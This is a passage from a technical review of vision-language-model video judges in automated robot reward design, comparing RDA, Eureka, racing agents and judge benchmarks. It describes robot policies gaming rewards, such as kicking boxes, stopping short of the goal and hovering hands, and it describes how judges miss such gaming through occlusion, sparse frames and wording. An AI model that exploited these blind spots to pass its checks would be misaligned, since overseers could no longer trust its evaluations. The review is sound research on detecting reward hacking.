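| Policy | Walk to the box | Put hands on it | Push it with the hands | Box at the mark | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: pushes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B: kicks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| C: rocks | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |
| D: sinks its hand in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The scores separate the push from the kick, which the success rate could not do. The feedback also includes a reason that identifies the hands as the problem. But the ejected box ties with the push if the images don't show the hand inside the box. The rocking ranks above the kick only because this list has two subtasks about hands and one about arrival. Dividing the same task differently could reverse that order.

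### A package pushed with the torso

The package task is the clearest example of RDA correcting a success achieved by the wrong means. Eureka's humanoid threw the package instead of gently pushing it. The benchmark's success test checks only whether the package's horizontal distance from the goal is less than 0.1 m.

GPT-5 divided the task into seven subtasks, and the third was to place both hands on the rear face of the package. Early in the search, RDA's policy reached a success rate of 1.0 but an alignment score of only 0.30, because the robot pushed the package by leaning its torso against it.

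The judge gave the third subtask a score of 0.5. Its explanation mentions the leaning, which the judge could have taken from the images, and also cites the hand-contact component, which was 0.14 at step 35 and 0.25 at step 40. The reward programs in Lee and colleagues' paper calculate that component from the positions of the hands relative to the package, not from a touch sensor, so hands that hover close to the surface would also score well.

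GPT-5 then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. In the code, it multiplied the rewards for moving the package forward by the lower of the two hands' contact scores, so a robot that uses one hand, or only its torso, now earns little from them. Over the later rounds, the alignment score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

The same repair would help with the box, but it might not be enough. Suppose the progress component counts only while a hand touches the box. The kick then loses its 20 points for progress, so its return drops from 65 to 45, below the push's 50. But a kicked box still receives the arrival bonus, and discounting makes an earlier arrival worth more. With γ = 0.99, the kick is worth about 41 and the push about 34, so training would still favour the kick. The arrival bonus would need a contact condition too. RDA's prompt specifies a large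 bonus whenever the success test passes, and a thrown package passes it.

### Robots that stop just short

Lee and colleagues also print a full analysis of one package rollout that never passes the success test. The robot pushes the package close to the goal, then stays crouched against the package from about step 312 until the episode ends at step 499. The judge identified the missing success bonus and attributed it to imprecise placement. It gave the last subtask 0.5, and its seven scores average 0.64.

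Another explanation is that stopping short gave more reward. In the first reward program printed for this task, success gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode. A robot that stands behind a motionless package 0.24 m from the goal gets at least 0.24 per step from three of the reward components alone. This adds up to more than 11 over the remaining 188 steps, with the discount factor of 0.98 that Lee and colleagues used. The robot would therefore lose reward by finishing the task, so this may be a case of reward without success.

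This is only a possible case because the printed rollout doesn't seem to belong to the printed program. The judge cites components, such as `reward_forward_push`, that the program doesn't contain. Later rounds reached full success, so the search somehow got past the problem.

The judge did diagnose this kind of gaming in another task, PlugCharger, in which a robot arm must insert a charger into a receptacle. The arm carried the charger to the receptacle and hovered there without inserting it. According to the judge, the distance reward had almost levelled off near the receptacle, so pushing further would have added little reward.

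The printed revision notes for PlugCharger describe a different failure, in which the arm turns the charger in the air without bringing it closer. The notes attribute this to a distance reward that is too steep, and the revision softens it from exp(−200d) to exp(−20d), where d is the distance in metres. This would make the hovering worse, because closing the last centimetre gains only 0.18 under the soft version, compared with 0.86 under the steep one. The new code also adds a component that rises sharply in the last centimetre, which does address the hovering. The notes may belong to another candidate. If they don't, GPT-5 misdiagnosed the failure but wrote a partly suitable repair.

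A correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. On a basketball task, the humanoid had to catch a ball and throw it into the basket. Lee and colleagues consistently saw the reward for catching suppress exploration of the throw. They suggest indicating the current subtask to the policy, which would require changing its inputs as well as the reward.

### The comparison with Eureka

Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 robot-arm tasks from the ManiSkill benchmark and four humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. They gave their version of Eureka the same model, GPT-5, along with the same instructions and training budget. These are the averages shown in the charts of the Lee and colleagues paper:

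| Reward | ManiSkill: alignment | ManiSkill: success | HumanoidBench: alignment | HumanoidBench: success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka with GPT-5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success test alone | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

(For the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench, the text of the paper gives 0.25 and 0.08 instead.)

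On ManiSkill, most of RDA's advantage comes from one task, PlugCharger, which only RDA solved. If that task counts as 1 for RDA and 0 for Eureka, average success on the other 11 tasks was about 0.95 for Eureka and about 0.89 for RDA. Numerical feedback seems to be enough for most of these short tasks, and Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

On HumanoidBench, RDA followed the instructions better but succeeded less often. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the lower success on some tasks and present alignment as their main contribution. The *RDA* project page lists the package task as one that only RDA solves, which is true only if throwing the package doesn't count as solving the task.

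Each method ran with three random seeds per task, so each method's HumanoidBench averages cover 12 runs. The 0.10 gap in success could easily be due to chance. The 0.23 gap in alignment is larger, but it also comes from only four tasks.

### What the alignment score measures

To calculate the alignment score, Lee and colleagues sent five videos of each trained policy, with the written instruction, to another vision-language model, GPT-4.1. It rated each video four times on a scale from 1 to 5. With three seeds, each task has 60 ratings of only 15 videos. GPT-4.1 received up to 50 images per video and no reward values. Lee and colleagues chose it over GPT-5 to reduce the risk that a model would rate its own output too favourably.

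They describe dividing the mean rating by 5 to get a score between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score would then be 0.2, but they report scores of 0.07 and 0.08. A formula that fits these values is

alignment = (mean rating − 1) / 4.

Under this formula, the torso push had a mean rating of 2.2 and the final package policy had a mean rating of 3.7. The rating instructions define 2 as mostly incorrect, 3 as partially correct and 4 as mostly correct with the goal achieved. The final policy was a clear improvement, but its mean rating was still below "mostly correct".

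The definitions of the alignment score cover both whether the robot reached the goal and how it got there. A policy that behaves acceptably but fails the task should get at most a 3, so higher success usually raises the alignment score too. A low average alignment score therefore doesn't by itself reveal success by the wrong means. Such success appears as high success scores with low alignment scores in the same episodes, as with the torso push. Averages of 0.5 for both success and alignment could mean that half the episodes were perfect and the rest useless, or that the robot threw the package in half the episodes and pushed it carefully but stopped short in the rest.

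GPT-4.1 also seems to have given high ratings to some rollouts that failed the benchmark's test. RDA's package policy had a success rate of 1.0 and an alignment score of 0.68. Given the overall averages, the other three humanoid tasks must have averaged about 0.23 for success and 0.71 for alignment. But the rating definitions allow a failure at most a 3, so even if every success got a 5, the alignment score for those tasks could only reach 0.61. Near misses could explain the high ratings, since a viewer can't easily tell from a video whether a package is 9 or 11 cm from its goal.

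The comparison also favours RDA for a reason unrelated to better behaviour. RDA selects and revises candidates using a vision-language model's judgements, and another vision-language model from the same company then scores the result. Eureka's search uses no such judgements. If both models miss the same fault, such as a hand hidden behind the robot's body, RDA can keep that fault and still score well. Human ratings would test this. The large gap on the package task is probably real, because throwing a package looks very different from pushing it with both hands, but a gap of a few points could come from biases the two models share.

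### Images or numbers

RDA prompts its judge, GPT-5, to describe the behaviour from the images and then classify success using the reward values. This worked well in the package task because the reward code happened to include a component for hand contact. But the judge is supposed to help correct that same code, and values from a component with a misleading name or a faulty formula could lead the judge to classify a failed attempt as a success.

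Lee and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that adds the parts of a system one at a time, on PlugCharger and the package task:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Starts each round from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adds video analysis | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adds subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The big improvement comes with the video analysis, but more of the total gain in alignment seems to come from PlugCharger than from the package task. The full system's alignment score of 0.84 is consistent with averaging 0.68 on the package task and 1.00 on PlugCharger, and Eureka's 0.31 with averaging 0.28 and 0.34. Alignment would then have risen by 0.40 on the package task, where Eureka succeeded by the wrong means, and by 0.66 on PlugCharger, where Eureka failed. A success rate of 0.83 is consistent with a system that always delivers the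 package and solves PlugCharger with two of three seeds, so the further gain from subtasks could come from a single run.

Besides images, this step adds written explanations and reward values from single episodes. RDA's judge also selects the winning candidate and explains its failures. Any of these could have contributed.

The paper's appendix gives two different accounts of the feedback that the Eureka baseline received. Lee and colleagues describe it as the mean, minimum and maximum of each component, but the baseline's prompt, printed in the same appendix, lists a value for every step from 0 to N. If the baseline received only the summary statistics, it had less information than the original Eureka, which also prints ten snapshots from training. If it received the full series, the prompt doesn't specify whether the steps belong to training or to one episode, and only a series from one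 episode would have matched the numbers that RDA's judge used.

*HuGo* (2026) tests more directly whether the images help, though its system revises the robot's control code instead of its reward code. A language model tried to improve humanoid policies that had almost never succeeded. One version received video frames and a numerical record of the rollout, and another received only the numbers. Without the frames, the average success rate fell by more than 40%. The paper attributes this to the numbers not showing how the humanoid was positioned when it touched the object.

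Combining evenly spaced frames with key frames chosen by the model worked better than using either kind alone. In the box example, evenly spaced frames would show the robot walking up and the box arriving, while a key frame could show whether a hand or a foot started the box moving.

With more images, RDA still needs several candidates per round. In the ablation, its success rate was 0.20 with one candidate, lower than Eureka's 0.50 with eight. RDA's success rate rose to 0.51 with two candidates and 0.90 with four. Its alignment was 0.46 with one candidate, 0.58 with two and 0.74 with four.

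### Racing agents compared in pairs

In the Gran Turismo system, Ma and colleagues use a video judge instead of the task score to choose among agents. The judge compares two agents at a time rather than scoring each one. The goal was to win races while obeying the rules and "maintaining good sportsmanship", which is hard to express as a formula.

After each round of training, the system has five agents and therefore ten pairs to compare. An evaluation recording lasts 10 to 30 minutes, but the judge uses only the first lap or the first three minutes, whichever is shorter. The system cuts this into 15-second clips at ten frames per second. For every clip, GPT-4.1 receives the frames and the matching game data for both agents, then describes and compares their driving. A language model reads all the descriptions and names the better agent, with no option to declare a tie.

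The system turns the ten preferences into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent a strength b so that

P(agent i beats agent j) = exp(bᵢ) / (exp(bᵢ) + exp(bⱼ)).

Ma and colleagues found it important to show the judge both clips together. An inaccurate description does less harm if the judge still correctly picks the agent that drove better.

However, a ranking can't show whether the best agent is good or only less bad than the others, because adding the same number to every b leaves all the probabilities unchanged. If all five candidates produced a kick in the box task, the judge would choose the best-looking kick, whereas RDA's subtask scores would be low for all five.

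Ma and colleagues compared their agents with GT Sophy, a racing agent that beat top human players with a reward that experts had spent a long time designing. Each agent started last against 19 cars driven by the game. They disqualified agents that spent more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. The limit on time off the track was necessary because some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts.

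They ran three versions of the search ten times each. Two included a person's written comments on the winning agent, and the third replaced those comments with a language model's description of the agent's driving.

| Version | Within the limits | Better average place than GT Sophy | Best agent's distance behind the leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five agents per round, video judge, human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 243 m |
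| One agent per round, human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 269 m |
| Five agents per round, video judge, model's description | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 320 m |

GT Sophy finished 318 m behind the leader on average, and a human expert 549 m. So the full system can match a carefully designed reward, but it does so in a minority of searches, and the distances in the table are from the best of ten.

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Even if the video judge had no effect, a gap as large as 10 out of 10 versus 8 out of 10 would occur almost half the time. The first version also trained five times as many agents per round, so any real improvement may come partly from the larger search.

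The third version gives better evidence about videos as feedback. It used the same judge to choose the winner but replaced human comments with a written description of the video, and seven of its ten final agents broke the limits on contact or time off the track. The description was clearly a poor substitute for human comments here.

The prompt may be partly responsible for the third version's failure. It told the model to describe the agent's behaviour objectively, without judging whether it was good or bad, and the system then inserted the description into the revision prompt as "ground truth" feedback. A description such as "the agent touches the car ahead in the second corner" leaves the reader to decide whether that is a fault. In RDA, the judge has to score each subtask and look for unintended behaviour. The third version's failure therefore doesn't prove that video feedback can't keep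 racing agents within the rules.

### How much the racing videos add

Ma and colleagues also checked the judge's preferences against those of ten people who knew the game. They took ten random rounds from the main experiment, with ten pairs of agents each, and asked the people to choose the better agent from the videos. At least two people rated each pair. The table shows how often different judges agreed with these people:

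| Judge | Agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Other people | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Random guessing would give 50%. With both inputs, the model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other, so its preferences were a reasonable replacement for a missing task score. Most of that agreement came from the game data. Adding the video raised agreement by less than three percentage points, or about three pairs out of 100, which is too few to rule out chance. These results are for GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and a newer model might get more information from the same frames.

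Video added little in the racing study but a lot in *HuGo*, probably because numerical data describe behaviour better in racing than in the humanoid tasks. The Gran Turismo system supplied named and documented variables, and the important events in a race, such as a car leaving the track or gaining a place, are easy to express in numbers. For the humanoid in Lee and colleagues' tasks, posture alone takes 76 position values per step, and a model would have to work out from them that the torso is leaning on a package.

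This suggests logging a quantity when it alone defines the violation, because logging takes fewer resources and is more exact than filming. Video is more useful for violations that nobody anticipated or that depend on the whole body.

Ma and colleagues also tried racing in reverse and drifting as much as possible, two goals that had no standard reward. One search for each was enough to get the behaviour, according to human evaluation, although they don't claim the driving was optimal.

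### Judges alongside code, or inside the reward

Krafton AI's *Prompt-to-Policy*, released in 2026, evaluates policies with both a video judge and a generated program. Given a request such as "do a backflip", one part of the system writes the reward and another writes the judging program. The system trains policies with several seeds and settings, and then the program and the video judge both evaluate them. A further step combines the two verdicts. If the policy fails, a language model revises the reward and can also change the training settings, which Eureka's language model cannot do.

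Using a test program and a video judge together can reveal problems that neither shows alone. If the program finds the box at the mark but the video judge reports a kick, the disagreement suggests success by the wrong means. If the video judge reports success but the program finds the box off the mark, the video may be misleading. This comparison helps only if the two judges make different mistakes. A language model writes the test program, so the program could contain the same misreading of the request as the reward code. Krafton AI's documentation describes the design but gives no measurements, so it's unclear how often the judges disagree or how often their disagreements help.

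*Embodied Learning of Reward for Musculoskeletal Control with Vision Language Models* (2025) uses a simpler arrangement to train simulated bodies driven by muscles. A vision-language model critiques the video, and a language model revises the reward code in response. The vision-language model's prompt lists the reward components and their weights, so the model can connect a fault in the movement to a particular line of code. The list could also lead the model to focus on what the code already rewards rather than what it leaves out.

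GROVE (Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts the visual judgement into the reward itself. Lee and colleagues describe it as extending Eureka with a reward based on CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. This reward can penalize behaviour that looks wrong without waiting for another revision. But a similarity score doesn't show what is wrong, and Lee and colleagues argue that very different failures can receive similar scores. Training also optimizes the policy directly to increase the visual score, so the policy may learn poses that match the text without performing the task. In RDA, the judge influences the policy only between training runs, through the choice of candidate and the revised code.

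## Where video judges go wrong

A video judge can reject a rollout that did the task or accept one that did not. A false acceptance hides gaming from the language model that revises the reward code, while a false rejection can lead the model to rewrite code that already works.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 videos of real robots. (RDA's first author is a different Lee.) Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5. Many of the videos are successful demonstrations, some of which Lee and colleagues turned into failures by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. The rest come from RoboArena, a collection of natural successes and failures by trained policies. The table lists the average distance from the correct ratings, which people had checked.

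| Model | Overall | RoboArena only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RoboReward 8B, trained for this purpose | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.49 | 1.83 |

All six did worse on the natural rollouts, which are closer to what a reward search produces. Errors also varied widely between data sets. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 on one laboratory's videos and by 1.37 on another's.

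Scores on this scale depend only on the final state, so a judge that gives the kick a 5 makes no error on this benchmark. Low error is evidence that a judge can detect reward earned without success, but not that it can detect success achieved by the wrong means.

The average error also treats a rating that is too high like one that is too low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, measured false acceptances and false rejections separately. They recorded a successful episode in a simulated grid world, changed the world (for example, by removing the goal), and replayed the same actions, which now failed. A reliable judge should accept the original and reject the altered version. The judges also saw a successful example of the task. These are the results for 432 such pairs:

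| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 64% | 61% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 53% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11% | 93% | 9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Tossing a coin for each video would get both right 25% of the time. Claude and Qwen have almost the same overall accuracy, about 50%, but Qwen would accept every failure and Claude only 7% of them.

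### What the images leave out

Few experiments vary one source of error at a time, so this table partly relies on reasoning from the box task.

| Source of error | What the judge can miss | Gaming it can conceal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Camera angle and occlusion | a hand or a gap behind another object | the ejected box, or a grasp that isn't one |
| Too few frames | events between two images | the kick and the ejected box |
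| Small distances | a gap of a few centimetres | a robot that stops just short and keeps collecting reward |
| Contact and force | whether the robot touches something, and how hard | a dangerously hard push, or the ejected box |
| Long episodes | brief events early in the episode | a kick followed by careful pushing |
| Wording of the question | which standard applies | any borderline case |

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) used a small judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives five frames and answers 1 for success or 0 for failure. On a task in which a robot arm puts a can in a container, the judge accepted 26.1% of clips in which the arm had not finished, often when the arm had only picked up the can. The camera angle may contribute, because a can held in front of a container might look as if it is inside.

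Five evenly spaced frames from a 100-step episode are 25 steps apart. A ten-step kick at a random moment has a 40% chance of appearing in at least one frame. If the robot's hand overlaps the box for only one step, the chance is 4%.

Giving the judge more frames doesn't necessarily help. On two tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues trained policies on verdicts from the full video, from five frames and from the last frame alone, and five frames gave the best policies. They suspect that a longer input makes judging harder. But this judge only had to decide whether the task was complete, and a few frames can show that without showing how the robot completed it.

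The judge did poorly on two tasks in which the arm must fit a nut over a peg. It recognized a third of the completed clips in one task and fewer than 1% in the other. Small distances may explain this, since a nut that has dropped into place looks much like one held just above it, especially in images only 224 pixels wide.

Images do not show force, so the robot that scratched an itch with more than 3,000 newtons could look gentle on video. Contact is also hard to judge. In a real-robot task from Gumbsch and colleagues, an arm had to cover a pot with a lid. The coded success test checks only whether the end of the arm is within about 3 cm of a target position, so the robot can pass while still holding the lid. The judge's final instruction counts that as a failure, but the judge sees only a front view, in which a gripper just above the lid may seem to touch it.

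These experiments provide little evidence about long episodes. RoboReward's models are for short tasks, and its real-robot episodes had at most 70 steps. If the number of images is fixed, the gaps between them widen as episodes get longer. RDA's 20 images would be 150 steps apart in a 3,000-step episode.

### One rollout, several verdicts

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, kept the video fixed and reworded the instruction. In one example, a judge gave opposite ratings, such as 1 and 5, for "Pick radish, then place in pink bowl" and "After picking radish, place in pink bowl". The benchmark has 2,390 real-robot episodes and 21,673 paraphrases. The next table shows how often the same episode received a failing rating (1 or 2) under one paraphrase and a passing rating (4 or 5) under another.

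| Judge | Synonyms | New sentence structure | Action rewritten as goal, or goal as action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 48% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5% | 14% | 16% |
| RoboReward 4B | 3% | 7% | 9% |

Each episode has about nine paraphrases, and it counts as a contradiction if even one verdict differs from the rest. A single rewording is less likely to change the verdict. In the last column's condition, replacing the original instruction with one paraphrase reversed GPT-5.1's verdict 10% of the time.

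This matters for RDA because GPT-5 may reword a subtask between rounds, so a higher score could come from the new wording instead of better behaviour. The benchmark doesn't test words such as "gently", because Jeung and colleagues discarded paraphrases that changed how the robot should act.

The presentation of the images can also affect verdicts. Zhang and colleagues kept the episode the same but added mild noise to the frames, changed their colours or contrast, or reversed their order while labelling them clearly. These changes switched verdicts between right and wrong in 12%, 9% and 21% of comparisons, respectively. Gains and losses nearly cancelled, so average accuracy moved by at most four percentage points. None of the 180 separate statistical comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, so it is uncertain which judges are sensitive to which change.

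In another comparison, the judge received the frames either in one grid or as separate images. Its verdict changed for 36% of successful episodes and 26% of failed ones. The prompt wording and run dates also differed, so the layout may not have caused all of these changes.

A judge's ratings can contradict its choices between videos. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a model rate robot videos one at a time and also choose the better of two. In 20.15% of the pairs in their training data, the video it preferred had the lower rating. For example, a judge could give the kick a 4 and the push a 3 but prefer the push when it sees both. RDA's scoring would then advance the kick, while the Gran Turismo system's pairwise comparison would favour the push.

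### Training on the verdict or reporting it

How much these errors matter depends on where the verdict enters the loop. Let V(τ, I) be the judge's verdict on rollout τ under instruction I. If the verdict is the reward, training searches for the policy with the highest

E[V(τ, I)],

the average verdict over its rollouts. It does not distinguish a real success from a failure that the judge accepts. In RDA, by contrast, the judge's errors can affect the policy only through the choice among candidates and the revision of the reward code.

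Suppose one in twenty of a robot's kicks looks like a push to the video judge because the robot's body hides its foot. If the judge's verdict is the reward, these kicks earn as much as pushes, so training can make them more frequent. If the judge only reports on a policy trained with reward code, the robot gains nothing by hiding its foot, and about 95% of its kicks remain visible.

Gumbsch and colleagues demonstrated the first case with a simulated arm that had to place a nut on a peg. They used the judge's verdict as the reward at every step. This reward rose during training, but the arm did not complete the task in any of five runs.

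The judge's errors on demonstrations suggest why. It accepted 5.3% of clips in which the task was unfinished but only 0.6% of clips in which it was complete. If those rates also held during training, finishing the task would have reduced the expected reward. Gumbsch and colleagues chose this set-up to make the problem obvious. Because the judge gives a verdict at every step, the robot can also collect reward repeatedly for the same false acceptance. In their main experiments, which used one verdict at the end of each episode, most of the judges still produced policies with little or no success. That alone is not evidence of gaming, because policies also fail when the judge rejects every rollout and the robot has nothing to learn from.

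Training on a judge's rewards can work. Lee and colleagues took a real robot arm that had already learned from demonstrations and continued its training with rewards from either people or a judge. They tested each policy 20 times.

| Source of reward | Moves a toy monkey | Opens a drawer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
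| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Training lasted only 6,000 steps, which could be as few as 86 full-length episodes, so there was little time for the arm's training to expose weaknesses in the judge. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found that more accurate judges led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83. But accuracy on one kind of video may not transfer to another. Gumbsch and colleagues got no meaningful policies from using RoboReward 8B on their simulated tasks, even after they tried other ways of scaling its ratings.

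The closest evidence for the reporting case comes from Jeung and colleagues, who used judges to choose the best of several recorded episodes. Among judges with similar average error, those that gave more consistent verdicts across paraphrases chose episodes with more real progress. This shows that unstable verdicts can harm selection even when the judge only chooses among recorded episodes. Jeung and colleagues didn't test what happens when a language model also revises the reward code and trains new policies.

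Revision can turn a judge's mistake into a training target. Suppose the judge can't distinguish hands that touch the box from hands that hover beside it. It reports that the hands are too far away, and the language model adds a reward for bringing them closer. The policy then learns to hover its hands beside the box, which the judge mistakes for contact. This happens even though the judge's verdict was never part of the reward.

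A direct comparison would use the same judge in both roles, on the same task, and measure real success independently. Neither Gumbsch and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues did this. RDA's results can't settle the question either, because another vision-language model rated the final policies. But the two roles clearly put different amounts of pressure on the judge. An RDA search on a humanoid task includes 120 judged rollouts, while the nut experiment used verdicts from hundreds of thousands of steps.

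### Prompts tuned on demonstrations

Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the judge's instruction before training begins. It takes three to ten successful demonstrations and cuts each one off at every step, which gives many unfinished clips and some finished ones. A second vision-language model reads the judge's mistakes and proposes a new instruction. The system keeps the new instruction if it improves

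(share of unfinished clips rejected) + 0.01 × (share of finished clips accepted).

It repeats this 100 times in each of ten separate searches and uses the best result. The weight of 0.01 makes false acceptances count far more than false rejections.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted: before → after | Finished clips accepted: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can into container | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
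| Nut onto peg (MetaWorld) | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Square nut onto peg (RoboMimic) | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |

These rates come from the same demonstrations that the system used to tune the instructions, so they probably overstate accuracy on new rollouts. As independent evidence, training with the tuned instructions raised success rates by up to 40% on the simulated tasks. On the real lid task, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original instruction, averaged over three runs.

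All the unfinished clips come from successful demonstrations, so none contains a kick or any other gaming. One tuned instruction for pushing a mug under a coffee machine requires that no part of the mug be visible on the table. A mug knocked to the floor would meet that requirement, though the instruction has others. An instruction for closing a box requires the box to be off the table, which isn't part of the task. These instructions fit the demonstrations, but a policy might satisfy them in other ways.

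The weighting also suits training better than reporting results to a language model. The tuned judge accepts only 6.7% of finished clips in the square-nut task. If it accepted successful full rollouts at the same rate and judged each independently, it would reject three out of three 81% of the time. A language model that relied on those verdicts would probably rewrite good reward code.

### State data, examples and other remedies

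Zhang and colleagues tested state data directly on 98 pairs of successful and failed episodes. The judge received images, facts from the simulator, or both. The facts excluded the goal, the reward and the outcome. The table shows how often the judge got both episodes in a pair right.

| Judge | Images | State data | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 77% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 93% | 99% |

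This suggests that many errors come from misreading the images rather than from reasoning badly about the task. The result may depend on the type of environment, since GPT-5.4's gain was no longer statistically certain when Zhang and colleagues allowed for differences between environments. The simulator's facts about a simple grid world are also complete enough to judge success, but a robot's log may not be.

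Showing a video judge an example of success may make it too lenient. In simulated indoor scenes, Zhang and colleagues tested the same 100 pairs with and without a successful reference episode. With the reference, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 79% of failures, up from 43%, and GPT-5.4 accepted 48%, up from 10%. The two tests used different instructions, so the example may not be the only cause. Still, Gumbsch and colleagues got worse policies on two tasks when they added a demonstration to the judge's prompt.

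In Zhang and colleagues' grid worlds, asking GPT-5.4 for an explanation made it stricter but not clearly better at telling success from failure. The share of failures it rejected rose from 54% to 88%, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 83% to 45%. The share of pairs it got completely right barely changed, rising from 37% to 40%.

Training on artificial failures helped RoboReward 4B more. Its average error was 1.45 without them, 1.08 with altered instructions only, and 0.85 with both altered instructions and shortened videos. But on RoboArena's natural rollouts, the kind of video a trained policy produces, the error was about 0.8 in all three cases, so the artificial failures didn't help there.

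TrustRoboReward corrects contradictory ratings before training a judge on them. It treats the pairwise choices as correct and changes the ratings as little as possible until they no longer conflict with those choices. If the push has a 3 and the kick a 4 but the judge chose the push, both become 3.5 and then round up to 4. This removes the contradiction but doesn't rank the push higher. The trained judge's ratings agreed with its choices in 71.9% of test cases, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5 mini and 57.3% for RoboReward 4B. A judge can make the same mistake in its ratings and its choices, so agreement between them doesn't show that either is accurate.

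Several camera views could show a hand or gap that one view hides. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest using demonstrations from more than one viewpoint when tuning instructions, but did not test this. For the ejected box, a side view could show the robot's arm entering the box, if one of the frames captures that step.

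## Comments from people

Instead of a vision-language model, a person can watch the rollout video and tell the reward-writing model what to change. People can misjudge a video too, but they have their own idea of how the robot should move, much of which the written instruction may leave out.

### Four comments on a running humanoid

In one of the 2023 Eureka experiments, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic report with a person's comments. The task was still to make a simulated humanoid run as fast as possible. The model wrote one reward program per round instead of 16 and received no task score or component curves.

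| Comment | Main changes in the next program | Resulting gait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It does forward squat jumps; make it run | rewards alternating legs and an upright torso, penalizes jumping | duck walk with a very low torso |
| 2. The legs alternate but the torso is very low; make it run upright | doubles the upright reward, penalizes a torso below 1 m, rewards height | hops on one foot |
| 3. It hops on one foot; make it run upright | penalizes unequal leg use and fast turning, drops both height terms | the next comment describes only the code |
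| 4. The low-torso penalty has gone; add it back | restores that penalty | the gait in the user test |

Ma and colleagues print all five programs, and the code suggests why the repairs kept leading to new unwanted gaits.

The second program rewards an upright torso with the term 1 − |1 − u|, where u is 1 when the torso is vertical and decreases as the torso tilts. The term doesn't depend on height, so the humanoid earned the full amount for the duck walk, in which it squats with a straight back. The program also receives an input called `termination_height` but never uses it, so squatting doesn't end the episode.

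The next comment mentioned the low torso, and the third program set the reward to −1 whenever the torso was below 1 m, then added a small reward for height. This discouraged the duck walk but not hopping, which keeps the torso high and vertical.

The reward for alternating legs may even have encouraged the hop. It is |q₁ − q₂|, the difference between two joint positions at the current timestep, so a robot that keeps one leg bent and the other straight earns as much as one that swaps them. The two joints may not be in the legs. In the joint list that Ma and colleagues print for another simulator's humanoid, the first two joints are in the waist. If IsaacGym uses the same order, this term rewards bending and twisting at the waist.

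The jump penalty has a clearer fault. It is supposed to count feet that are off the ground, but it reads entries 54 and 55 of the robot's state, which are the forces in two joints, while the force-sensor readings start at entry 75. The code also adds up the zeros across all the simulated robots and subtracts that total from each robot's reward. A robot could not reduce the penalty by keeping its feet on the ground.

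To stop the hopping, the fourth program added a penalty for not using both legs equally, |q₁ + q₂ − 1|. If both joints are at 0.5, the penalty is zero and so is the reward for alternating legs. If one joint stays at 0.9 and the other at 0.1, the penalty is still zero, but the reward is 0.8. The program therefore rewards holding an uneven pose more than holding an even one, although the penalty was meant to do the opposite.

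The fourth comment was about the code rather than the gait. The person noticed that the model had removed the previous round's penalty for a low torso. Ma and colleagues tried to keep the comments colloquial so that they would require no expertise, but this one required comparing two programs. It mentioned only the penalty, so the model restored the penalty but not the height reward, which it had removed at the same time.

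Short memory doesn't seem to explain the loss. The model's final reply mentions the duck walk, which appears in neither the fourth comment nor the fourth program, so the model probably still had the earlier conversation.

### A slower run that most viewers preferred

The final program still contained the faulty jump penalty and the two doubtful leg terms, but the humanoid's gait had improved. Ma and colleagues showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of this humanoid and one of the best humanoid from the ordinary Eureka search. The students had not worked on the project, and their experience with reinforcement learning varied.

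| Feedback during the search | Forward speed | Viewers who preferred it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic report | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Human comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

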